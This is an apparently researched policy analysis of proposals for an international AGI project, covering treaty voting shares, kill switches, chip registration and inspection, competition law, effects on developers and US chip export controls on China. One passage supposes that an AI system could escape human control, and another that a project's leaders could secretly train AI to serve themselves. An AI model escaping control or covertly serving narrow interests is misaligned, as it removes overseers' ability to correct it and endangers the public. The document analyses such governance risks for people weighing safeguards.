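MacAskill's plan for Forethought sets the limit at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. The plan is closer to a licensing system than a complete ban, because members could exceed the limit if the project approved and could check that the new model could not automate much AI research.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. Half of this 10 per cent would be divided equally and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to companies and other countries, and the proceeds would help pay for successive training runs.

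Shareholders vote in proportion to their shares, except for companies, which have no vote. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its goals and when to release it.

The founders' agreement may be the only real check on the United States. If companies bought all 23 per cent of the shares on sale, and those shares were not counted in votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over two-thirds. Six of the nine founders would still have to agree, so any four allies could block a major decision.

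The allies could not vote to punish the United States for breaking the rules, because enforcement is a major decision and they could not reach the required two-thirds of the votes without it. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for its data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its trained models and divide the parts among the founders, two-thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them.

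If any founder could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand could threaten to halt the whole project over an unrelated dispute. If several founders had to agree, the United States might seize the data centres on its territory and disable the switches before they agreed.

### How the original Intelsat lost its monopoly

The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run one global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, which was exactly the combined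 share of Canada, Australia and Japan.

The interim agreements did not allow members to set up regional satellite systems. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they did not have the technology, so the restriction made little difference to them at first. The United States had also promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the US share of the votes could not exceed 40 per cent, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate systems.

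Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. Competition came gradually, from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones such as Eutelsat and Arabsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, partly because competition had forced prices down and partly because the end of the Cold War had made it less useful to the United States.

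MacAskill's treaty would also be temporary, since members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A restriction that lasted nine years, as Intelsat's did, might be long enough for a project that needed a lead only during an intelligence explosion. But most of Intelsat's members agreed not to build something they could not yet build, whereas China would have to stop work it is already doing. Fibre-optic cables also took business from Intelsat without breaking any rule about satellites. Better algorithms could similarly let developers build more capable AI without exceeding a limit on training compute.

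### How to find and gather the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations for everyone, with no exception for an international project. The paper lists a carefully monitored global project as one possible condition for lifting the ban. Its method of gathering chips would suit such a project, or MAGIC, equally well.

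Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would send an international body a register of the chips' locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners could not move chips without 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

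The largest data centres are easy to find because they are big and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. To find smaller ones, governments could search sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report them. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

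The level of the training limit therefore makes a great difference to enforcement. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed, a developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need the following:

| Limit | H100s needed | Cost at 2025 prices | Could inspectors find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MAGIC) | about 120 | $4 million | Perhaps not |
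| 10²⁷ (Intelsat for AGI) | about 120,000 | $4 billion | Almost certainly |

MacAskill's limit is much easier to enforce, but it allows much more powerful systems outside the project. It would also become harder to enforce if members lowered it to keep pace with better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 3-fold a year, a training run that now takes 120,000 chips would take 1,000 in a little over four years, or in less than three years at the 6-fold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research too, and check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research.

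Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth tracking down even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, however small a share of the total they are. Suppose a search missed 1 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. If one developer had all 160,000 of the missed H100-equivalents, it could reach even MacAskill's limit in about ten weeks.

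Governments could consolidate chips without buying them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, and the owners of small clusters could move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. A project that wanted to use the chips itself would still need to rent or buy them. The American government can seize private property, including chips, for public purposes, but it must pay fair compensation.

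### Would competition law stop companies from pooling their work?

If the leading American developers agreed among themselves to merge their frontier work and train nothing outside the joint project, they would probably face problems under competition law. American courts hold some agreements between competitors illegal without weighing their benefits, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives limiting output and dividing markets as examples. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. The US Supreme Court once rejected an argument that price competition between engineers was unsafe, reasoning that Congress had already chosen to protect competition.

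This became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together and asked for a narrow waiver. Such an agreement is less drastic than a merger, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it too could count as a restriction on output or innovation. The law firm thinks existing protections for joint research would cover it only partly.

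Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

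The Justice Department, which also enforces competition law, has sounded more flexible. In April, its acting antitrust chief told a conference that he was open to "creative solutions", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). His successor has offered to meet any developer with a concern. Some former officials think that companies can already work together on safety without an exemption. But the precedent they often cite, a 2014 policy statement, covers sharing technical information on cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* doubts that it settles whether companies may coordinate their output or the pace of development, which would be a smaller step than merging their frontier work.

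European law could also be an obstacle. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Developers that agreed not to build better models would be in a similar position. Two of MacAskill's founding countries, Germany and the Netherlands, are in the EU, so the project would need the Commission's cooperation.

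A law requiring companies to pool their work would avoid much of this difficulty, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other. Governments would have to act early, though. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that fear of prosecution may deter companies from working together, even if it is unfounded.

### Would countries join and stay?

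The United States would give up the most by joining the project, because it has most of the leading developers and chips. In return it would share the costs, get priority access to its allies' chip supplies and perhaps find it easier to recruit their researchers. MacAskill thinks the United States is more likely to join if its leaders expect an intelligence explosion, although he doubts that they will. Leaders who expect one might also conclude that they should keep the technology to themselves.

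America's allies would gain a say in a technology they might otherwise have to buy on American terms. Allies that host an essential supplier, such as the Netherlands, could hold out for more than their small shareholding.

China would gain little money from staying in good standing. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and 190 countries qualified, China would receive roughly $9 billion, almost all of it because of its large population. That is about 0.05 per cent of its economy. Access to AI-related trade and a promise that members would not use AI against China would be worth far more, if China believed the promise.

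Staying out also becomes more attractive as others join. Suppose five countries can train frontier models. If four join the project and stop training their own, the fifth has one competitor, the project, instead of four. Belfield worries about "compute havens", whose loose rules would attract developers as tax havens attract money. He thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, might resent limits on their supply. Members could refuse to sell chips to a haven, but this would work only if every major supplier refused.

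A country might also join and then cheat. Suppose keeping the rules is worth 10 to it, a secret lead in AI is worth 100, and getting caught is worth minus 50. Cheating then has the higher expected value if the chance of detection is below 60 per cent. If the secret lead is worth 1,000, that threshold rises to about 94 per cent. The agreement would therefore need its best inspectors when governments thought they were close to AI that would give them a decisive advantage. Even a government that did not want a lead might cheat because it suspected the others of doing so.

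Random checks would catch a large diversion of registered chips. If a country registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who looked for 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it moved only 120, enough to break MAGIC's limit in 100 days, the chance would be about 30 per cent. Inspectors would need to look for about 2,500 chips to raise it to 95 per cent.

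Inspectors might eventually be able to check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded question and timing the reply, since replies from farther away take longer to arrive. But neither method would find chips that were never registered. Scher and colleagues propose looking for those through intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They estimate that secure on-chip controls are two to five years away, and that building them into new chips or adding them to old ones would take more time after that.

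A joint project would make some kinds of cheating harder, because people from several countries would know about its large training runs. It would not stop a member from openly leaving. Some members might vote against sanctions, because imposing them would hurt their own countries too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with its chips intact could start large training runs soon after leaving. If members had destroyed their chips and shut down the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but a project that wanted to use the chips could hardly agree to destroy them.

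### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments have not agreed to anything like MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI. Pax Silica's members have not agreed to register their chips, admit inspectors or stop frontier training outside a joint project. The European Future AI Initiative also does not restrict other developers.

The export controls that Taiwan promised in October will have more practical force because they can stop a sale, but they will not give an international project any claim on the chips.

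## What would happen to other developers in member countries?

An international AI project would probably affect companies in its member countries first, because the United States is a likely member and most of the leading developers are American. The effect on each company would depend mainly on whether the project hires it and how large a model the company wants to train.

### The company that gets the contract

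In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, the project hires one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its AI. The project pays for their very large training runs, so the chosen companies no longer have to raise the money for chips themselves.

But the project would own the resulting models, and it could pass the rights to a company only through the treaty's procedure for major decisions. A contractor that spent $100 billion of the project's money for a 10 per cent fee would earn $10 billion with little risk, but its investors might have hoped to make $50 billion by selling the model themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that AI companies may find contract work less attractive than running their own projects.

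The contractor might also lose its position. COMSAT, a private company that the US government set up in the 1960s, managed the satellite network Intelsat for its first 15 years. According to Forethought, COMSAT then lost that role under the permanent agreements. An AI contractor might be harder to replace because its staff would know how the project's models worked.

The contractor's staff would have to accept strict security measures. MacAskill thinks researchers who would refuse to work on an American government project might accept these measures for an international one. However, shares in a contractor would probably rise less than shares in a company that owned its models, so the contractor might have to pay its staff more in cash.

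### The companies left out

A leading developer without a contract could still sell its existing models and train smaller ones, but under the draft treaty it would need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. Its smaller models would get better as methods improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 6-fold a year, a training run at the limit two years from now would match one 36 times as large today. The company might stay in business for years, unless the project lowered the limit or sold much better AI to the same customers.

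The company would still owe rent on any chips it had booked for future training. It might be able to transfer those bookings to the project, which would need the chips. Many of its researchers would probably leave for the contractor, since nobody else could offer them work on the largest models.

Investors would lose the profits they had expected from future frontier models. If a ban let a company keep its chips, the company might not be entitled to the compensation it would get if the government seized them. Investors could instead buy shares in the project, although MacAskill's draft is unclear about who may do so. It invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion to become members, but elsewhere it allows any company or individual to buy shares.

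Intelsat's history suggests one way to compensate an industry. The United States created COMSAT partly to keep the telephone company AT&T from monopolizing satellite communications, but it still gave communications carriers half of COMSAT's shares and six of the 15 seats on its board. AI companies might oppose a project less if they had a similar stake in it.

Belfield's plan to start with a pilot would give other developers more time, but investors would worry about the eventual merger from the start. If a company is worth $100 billion independently and $40 billion in a forced merger, and investors think the two are equally likely, they will value it at about $70 billion. The pilot could therefore make it harder for competitors to raise money even before the pilot had bought many chips. A government that promised the contract to whichever company was ahead on a certain date would also give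 every company a reason to rush until then.

### Start-ups and universities

The training limit matters much more to small organisations under MAGIC than under MacAskill's plan. Many start-ups and some universities could afford the $4 million of chips needed to reach MAGIC's limit in 100 days, but very few could afford the $4 billion needed to reach MacAskill's.

Other developers would probably notice a change in chip prices first. A university with $1 million could buy about 32 H100s at 2025 prices. If the project raised the merged developers' share of new chips from 38 to 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, the price would roughly triple and the university could buy only about ten. A ban without large purchases would lower the price instead. If excluded developers cancelled a fifth of the world's chip orders, it would fall by about 20 per cent, assuming the same elasticities of 0.2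 for supply and 0.8 for other buyers' demand. Universities might therefore be better off if the project restricted its rivals by law than if it bought up their chips.

Universities are already short of compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) warns that universities that rely on free credits from cloud companies may choose research that suits the companies' platforms. Researchers without enough compute can't check what developers claim about their largest models. If one project had all of those models, outsiders would need its permission to study them.

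In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposes a shared research centre with frontier-scale compute, funded by public and philanthropic money. An international project could supply the chips. One per cent of the compute the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025 would be 61,000 H100-equivalents, several times what the new European laboratory expects to borrow.

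If the leading developers merged, start-ups that sell training environments would have one large customer that could largely set the price, and investors would probably put less money into new start-ups of this kind. Start-ups and universities would also struggle to match the project's salaries, though they might recruit people who did not want to work for a government monopoly.

### Firms that build on other people's models

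A company that sells a legal research assistant, for example, may not train any large models. It pays a developer each time its product uses the developer's AI, so the price of access matters more to it than the price of chips. Suppose it charges each customer $20 a month and pays $5 of that to the developer. If a sole supplier raised the fee to $12, the company's margin would fall from $15 to $8, and it would have no equally good model to switch to.

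Switching AI suppliers is already difficult for companies that have built their software and trained their staff around one. Suppliers can also change their terms. Konwinski describes a policy under which Anthropic's AI could give worse answers, without warning, to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. If an international project were the only supplier and adopted a similar policy, its customers could not switch to another.

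Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests limiting a single project to safety testing and pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The project would have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further for particular uses) and compete to sell access.

This arrangement would give excluded developers a business and leave other firms with a choice of suppliers. It might suit some firms better than the present market, if the rules kept the project from selling products that competed with theirs. But the project could later stop sharing its best models. Unlike companies in a competitive market, it would not lose customers to rivals by withholding them, so it would share them only as long as its rules required it.

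### Restricting only automated AI research

Member countries could still allow other developers to do much of their frontier training. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both above a set size and aimed at dangerous abilities. Those abilities include automating AI research or chip design, and helping to make technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other companies could still train very large models for purposes such as forecasting or medicine.

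| Organisation | All outside frontier training banned | Only dangerous abilities restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Trains all the largest models | Alone may build AI that automates AI research |
| Leading developer without a contract | Sells older and smaller models | Trains other frontier models under inspection |
| Start-up or university | Cannot grow into a frontier developer | Can do so, but has to compete for chips |
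| Firm building on others' models | Depends on the project for the best AI | Can choose between several frontier suppliers |

Forethought describes two ways to enforce the narrower restriction. Companies could apply for permission before each large training run and accept oversight, or the law could forbid AI that exceeds the size limit and meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. The permission system is more restrictive but less risky.

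Only a few companies would be training models this large, so inspectors could test each model repeatedly during training, and the project could place supervisors inside each company. Companies would have less reason to cheat, because they could make large profits from permitted AI and might lose the right to train models if caught. Governments could give them further reasons to cooperate, such as subsidies, prizes and promises to buy useful systems.

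Deciding what counts as automating AI research would be hard. Much of that research is writing and testing software, which companies also pay for AI to do. A strict rule would make commercial models less useful, and a loose one would allow much of what the project was trying to prevent. Forethought compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without listing every possible fraud. But courts usually judge a fraud after it has happened, while an inspector would have to judge what a model might do later. For example, a customer might fine-tune a permitted model so that it could do the forbidden research.

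The narrower restriction would also make it harder to corner the market, because other companies would keep buying chips and hiring researchers. If one of them decided to break the rules, it would already have everything it needed. A total ban would give the project more warning, because an excluded company would first have to rebuild its research team and perhaps its stock of chips.

### Is one project better than several?

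Forethought's 2024 note discusses whether western governments should centralise AGI development in a single project. It calls the answer "very unclear", but tentatively concludes that centralising would be harmful because it would concentrate too much power.

Merging would allow larger training runs. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Since the largest training runs grow about 3.7-fold a year, pooling that compute might bring the work forward by almost a year. But the project could easily lose that time to committees and the difficulties of merging five companies. It might also pursue fewer ideas than five independent companies would, unless its managers allowed teams to disagree about what to try.

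A single project would also stop companies in member countries from racing against each other. Teams inside the project might still compete for chips and attention, but its leaders could order them all to pause. Forethought thinks regulation could achieve some of this without a merger, for example by requiring companies to get a central body's approval for every significant advance. But competition has some safety benefits, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

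The case for merging looks stronger on security. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 per cent chance of losing its best model to thieves in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then:

1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

One project with a 10 per cent risk would be much safer than five companies that each had the same risk. To be as safe as the project, the five would each have to reduce their risk to about 2 per cent. Governments could help by protecting the companies or requiring better security. But a single project would also be a more attractive target and might employ more people who could leak its secrets. Its risk could therefore be well above 10 per cent, though it would have to exceed 41 per cent, the combined risk of the five companies at 10 per cent each, before they were safer.

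The same arithmetic applies to accidents if each company might independently build a system that escapes human control. But the companies use similar methods, so their mistakes may not be independent. If the international project made a serious mistake, it would have no competitors with the knowledge and incentive to notice.

Forethought opposes a single project mainly because it would lack outside checks. The people running it would have better AI than anyone else and close ties to the government. They might secretly train the AI to serve themselves, and few independent experts would be able to find out. Forethought worries that this could lead to a coup, and has seen no plan that comes close to preventing a powerful project from ignoring the limits on it.

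Rising training costs may reduce the number of AI developers without reducing it to one, although some people think they will leave only one project even without an international project. If a frontier model costs $100 billion to develop and customers will pay $250 billion in total, two companies can each take in $125 billion and make a profit of $25 billion.

Forethought also suggests limiting a leading company's advantage by requiring it to sell its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute accounts for both the amount of compute and improvements in methods. If compute grows 3.7-fold a year and methods improve 6-fold, competitors could always buy a model about nine months behind the leader's best.

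### Why MacAskill still supports an international project

The 2024 note mostly compares one American-led project with several western ones. MacAskill's January 2026 note for Forethought, which tentatively favours an international project, instead compares it with a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project led by the United Nations.

In an international project, unlike a purely American one, other governments could limit what any one country did with the AI. MacAskill also thinks that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. If one leader in ten would abuse such power, and nine leaders decided independently, the chance that a majority would abuse it would be less than one in 1,000. Under his plan, however, the United States could make most decisions alone, so this protection would apply only to major ones.

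This argument doesn't show that an international project would be better than regulated companies. MacAskill lists much the same advantages and disadvantages of each as the 2024 note, and Forethought's forum edition refers readers to an earlier review with "a different tentative conclusion". He gives more weight to a short monopoly that would let the project pause during an intelligence explosion. The 2024 note is more optimistic about regulating several companies, and puts the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates.

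The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether allied governments would restrain the project better than companies restrain each other. Companies restrain each other by competing for customers, even when they don't want to cooperate. Allied governments would have to agree to use their votes, and their kill switches would have to work against a determined American government. Several regulated companies look safer than the project unless the treaty can provide stronger safeguards than votes and kill switches, or racing between the companies proves impossible to control.

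### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Governments would still regulate the technology and could stop unsafe products. They would also promise not to seize the companies, and the companies might put some of their data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

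His main reason is that property rights and company law have lasted a long time, while a new international body might break down under pressure. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Rival countries could also invest in it, which might make them slightly less eager to race against it. He also thinks his model would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation and could rely largely on private money.

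Bostrom argues that letting people around the world own shares in AI developers would spread influence more widely than an American government project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has almost everything. Share ownership around the world has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project that every American controlled equally, with no say for anyone else, would have a coefficient of 0.96.

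That advantage almost disappears in a comparison with an international project. MacAskill's nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or just over 9 per cent of the world's population. If they all had equal influence and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.91. The true distribution would be less equal among the founders, because the United States would have most of the votes, but people in other countries would receive some of the shares.

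Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Start-ups, customers and excluded developers would be in much the same position as now if there were several. If there were only one, governments might help it buy its competitors, exempt it from competition law and restrict everyone else's access to chips. Other companies in the same country would then be little better off than under an international project, except that their investors could freely buy shares in the winner.

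The model also has problems that an intergovernmental project might avoid. Most of the tax on a company's profits would go to its home country, and other governments might consider a joint public project more legitimate. A government might also be tempted to nationalise a very profitable AI company that employed few people, especially if voters blamed it for taking their jobs. Bostrom acknowledges that in a fast-moving crisis the company might have to work so closely with the government that shareholders would need extra protection.

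He also doubts that any currently feasible international project would be large enough to gain a commanding lead, even though it could absorb a significant share of the world's compute and talent. Members would still have to shut down or restrict other developers, including their own companies. Those companies would probably accept open global investment more readily, at least in the version that lets several of them keep competing.

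## Could developers in excluded countries keep up?

A developer in a member country could still sell its older models or work for the project, but one in an excluded country might get no new chips from the members. The best evidence of how this would affect excluded developers comes from China, because the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it since October 2022. These controls had large gaps and changed often, so a project that closed the gaps might set excluded developers back further.

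### Four years of American controls

Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* gives most of this history. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* adds the brief halt to sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

| Date | What the United States did | Effect on China's supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking technology to China | Tighter |
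| October 2023 | Covered chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and Chinese companies' operations abroad | Tighter |
| January–May 2025 | Announced a worldwide licence requirement, then dropped it days before it took effect | Gaps stayed open |
| April–July 2025 | Halted sales of the H20, then allowed them again | Tighter, then looser |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allowed sales of Nvidia's better H200 under licence | Looser |
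| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Required licences for five more countries and restricted sales to foreign data centres that rent a lot of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

A project might want to copy the American rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues American export licences, stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that could make equal or better chips for American customers, and it may send China at most half as many of each product as it has shipped to customers in the United States.

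This works like a priority order combined with an export licence. Members' developers get what they want first, chipmakers keep some of their Chinese revenue, and Chinese developers get older chips. A limit that looks strict can still let many chips through. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026.

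Hardly any of the approved chips seem to have arrived in China. About ten companies had permission by May, but none had received a delivery, and in July an American official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

### How much compute can Chinese developers use?

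Abecassis and colleagues use Epoch AI's data on computing clusters to estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. In October 2025, that data showed 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. That is about 1.4 million in total, while chipmakers had sold around 20 million by the end of the year. Because the sample is small, the percentages could be quite wrong if some countries' clusters are easier to find than others'.

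Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of AI chips, or about a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's estimate in *AI Chip Owners*. The estimate includes Huawei's chips and the weaker models that American companies made for China. It leaves out smuggled chips and counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. Chinese developers can therefore use more than 5 per cent, but it is hard to tell how much more.

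Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. At 2025 prices, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100s. Nvidia has built software that could show which country a chip is in, but Reuters reports that the company opposes a proposed law that would require such checks.

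Renting is simpler than smuggling, because the chips never enter China. Companies in Singapore and some other countries could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, and many rented them to Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The institute presumably made that estimate before the new restrictions.

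Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain that under the May guidance, a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. The US government says this has been the rule since 2023, but Quartz (2026) reports that some subsidiaries may have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let data centres that otherwise follow the rules keep using the chips they already had, so the guidance mainly affected the supply of new chips, as most export controls do.

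If Chinese companies had a million H100-equivalents of their own and 300,000 smuggled ones at the end of 2025, and rented a quarter of all the compute they used, they would have had roughly 1.7 million in total. That is just under 9 per cent of the world's compute, and about as much as OpenAI alone was using.

### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

The licence applications suggest that they are. Companies asked to send China 3.4 million chips in six months. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so this was more than three times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, but even the 879,000 chips that the government approved would have nearly doubled what Chinese companies had.

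Chinese developers have also said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money had never been one. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while American companies could put far more into research. Both had some reason to exaggerate, since a shortage makes their results look more impressive, but they had little to gain commercially from telling customers about it.

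Domestic production has not filled the gap. Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's best-known AI chips, and relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading foundry, to make them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from South Korean and American companies.

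In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have provided only about 1.5 per cent of the compute the world added in 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Huawei has probably increased its output since.

Software also makes it hard to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target date of 2027. But other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite and test a lot of code to change. Huawei also has trouble finding customers abroad, whose purchases could help fund its expansion. In May 2025, the American government warned that using certain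 Ascend chips anywhere might break its export rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

### How far behind are their models?

Chinese models are closer to the frontier than one might expect from the chip figures. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so this lag is a reasonable guide to China's. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated a lag of four to seven months, but it looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

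Critics of the controls might conclude that they failed. But a developer with far less compute would be only a few months behind anyway, because the frontier moves so fast. At the rates used earlier, 3.7-fold a year for compute and 6-fold for methods, effective compute grows about 22-fold a year. A developer that knows the same methods but has a fraction *c* of the leader's compute is therefore behind by:

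lag in years = log(1 ÷ *c*) ÷ log 22

| Compute for the largest training run, compared with the leader's | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| One-third | 4 months |
| One-tenth | 9 months |
| One-thirtieth | 13 months |

This formula gives a four-month lag for a developer with a third of the leader's compute. If Chinese developers have less than a third, they are doing better than the formula predicts, perhaps by distilling American models or using their chips more efficiently. If progress slowed until effective compute grew only 5-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind instead of nine.

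The controls also did not completely deny Chinese developers the best chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. This is one person's claim and needs confirmation. If he is right, these companies' results show what developers can do with limited access to the newest chips, rather than none.

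Technical knowledge spreads much more easily than chips, so a developer that is short of chips can still learn new methods. But a Chinese developer could match an American model's test scores and still lack the chips to serve nearly as many customers. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100-equivalents to serve its customers, and all Chinese companies together owned only slightly more than that at the end of 2025.

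A shortage of chips would become more serious if AI systems did most AI research, because fewer chips would then also mean fewer researchers. An excluded country that started only a few months behind might quickly fall further behind.

A lack of chips only partly explains why some developers lag behind the frontier. European AI companies could buy the chips that China could not, yet *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts them 6 to 12 months behind. Shortages of capital and leading researchers, along with expensive electricity, probably held them back. China has plenty of researchers, as well as companies willing to spend heavily. With free access to chips, its developers might have had almost no lag, so export controls may have set them back several months. That estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

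### Retaliation

An excluded country can withhold inputs too. In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons, and of superhard materials. It also tightened its checks on graphite. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), most observers saw these measures as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology.

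In April 2025, during a wider dispute over tariffs, China put export controls on seven rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and many industrial processes. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that China greatly expanded those controls in October and added lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds. Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce later that month, and China paused many of the measures for a year.

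The United States also made a concession. From 10 November 2025, it suspended for a year a rule it had published only six weeks earlier (Federal Register, 2025). The rule extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted businesses. A month after the suspension, Trump allowed sales of the H200. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes that he and Xi had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips at their meeting.

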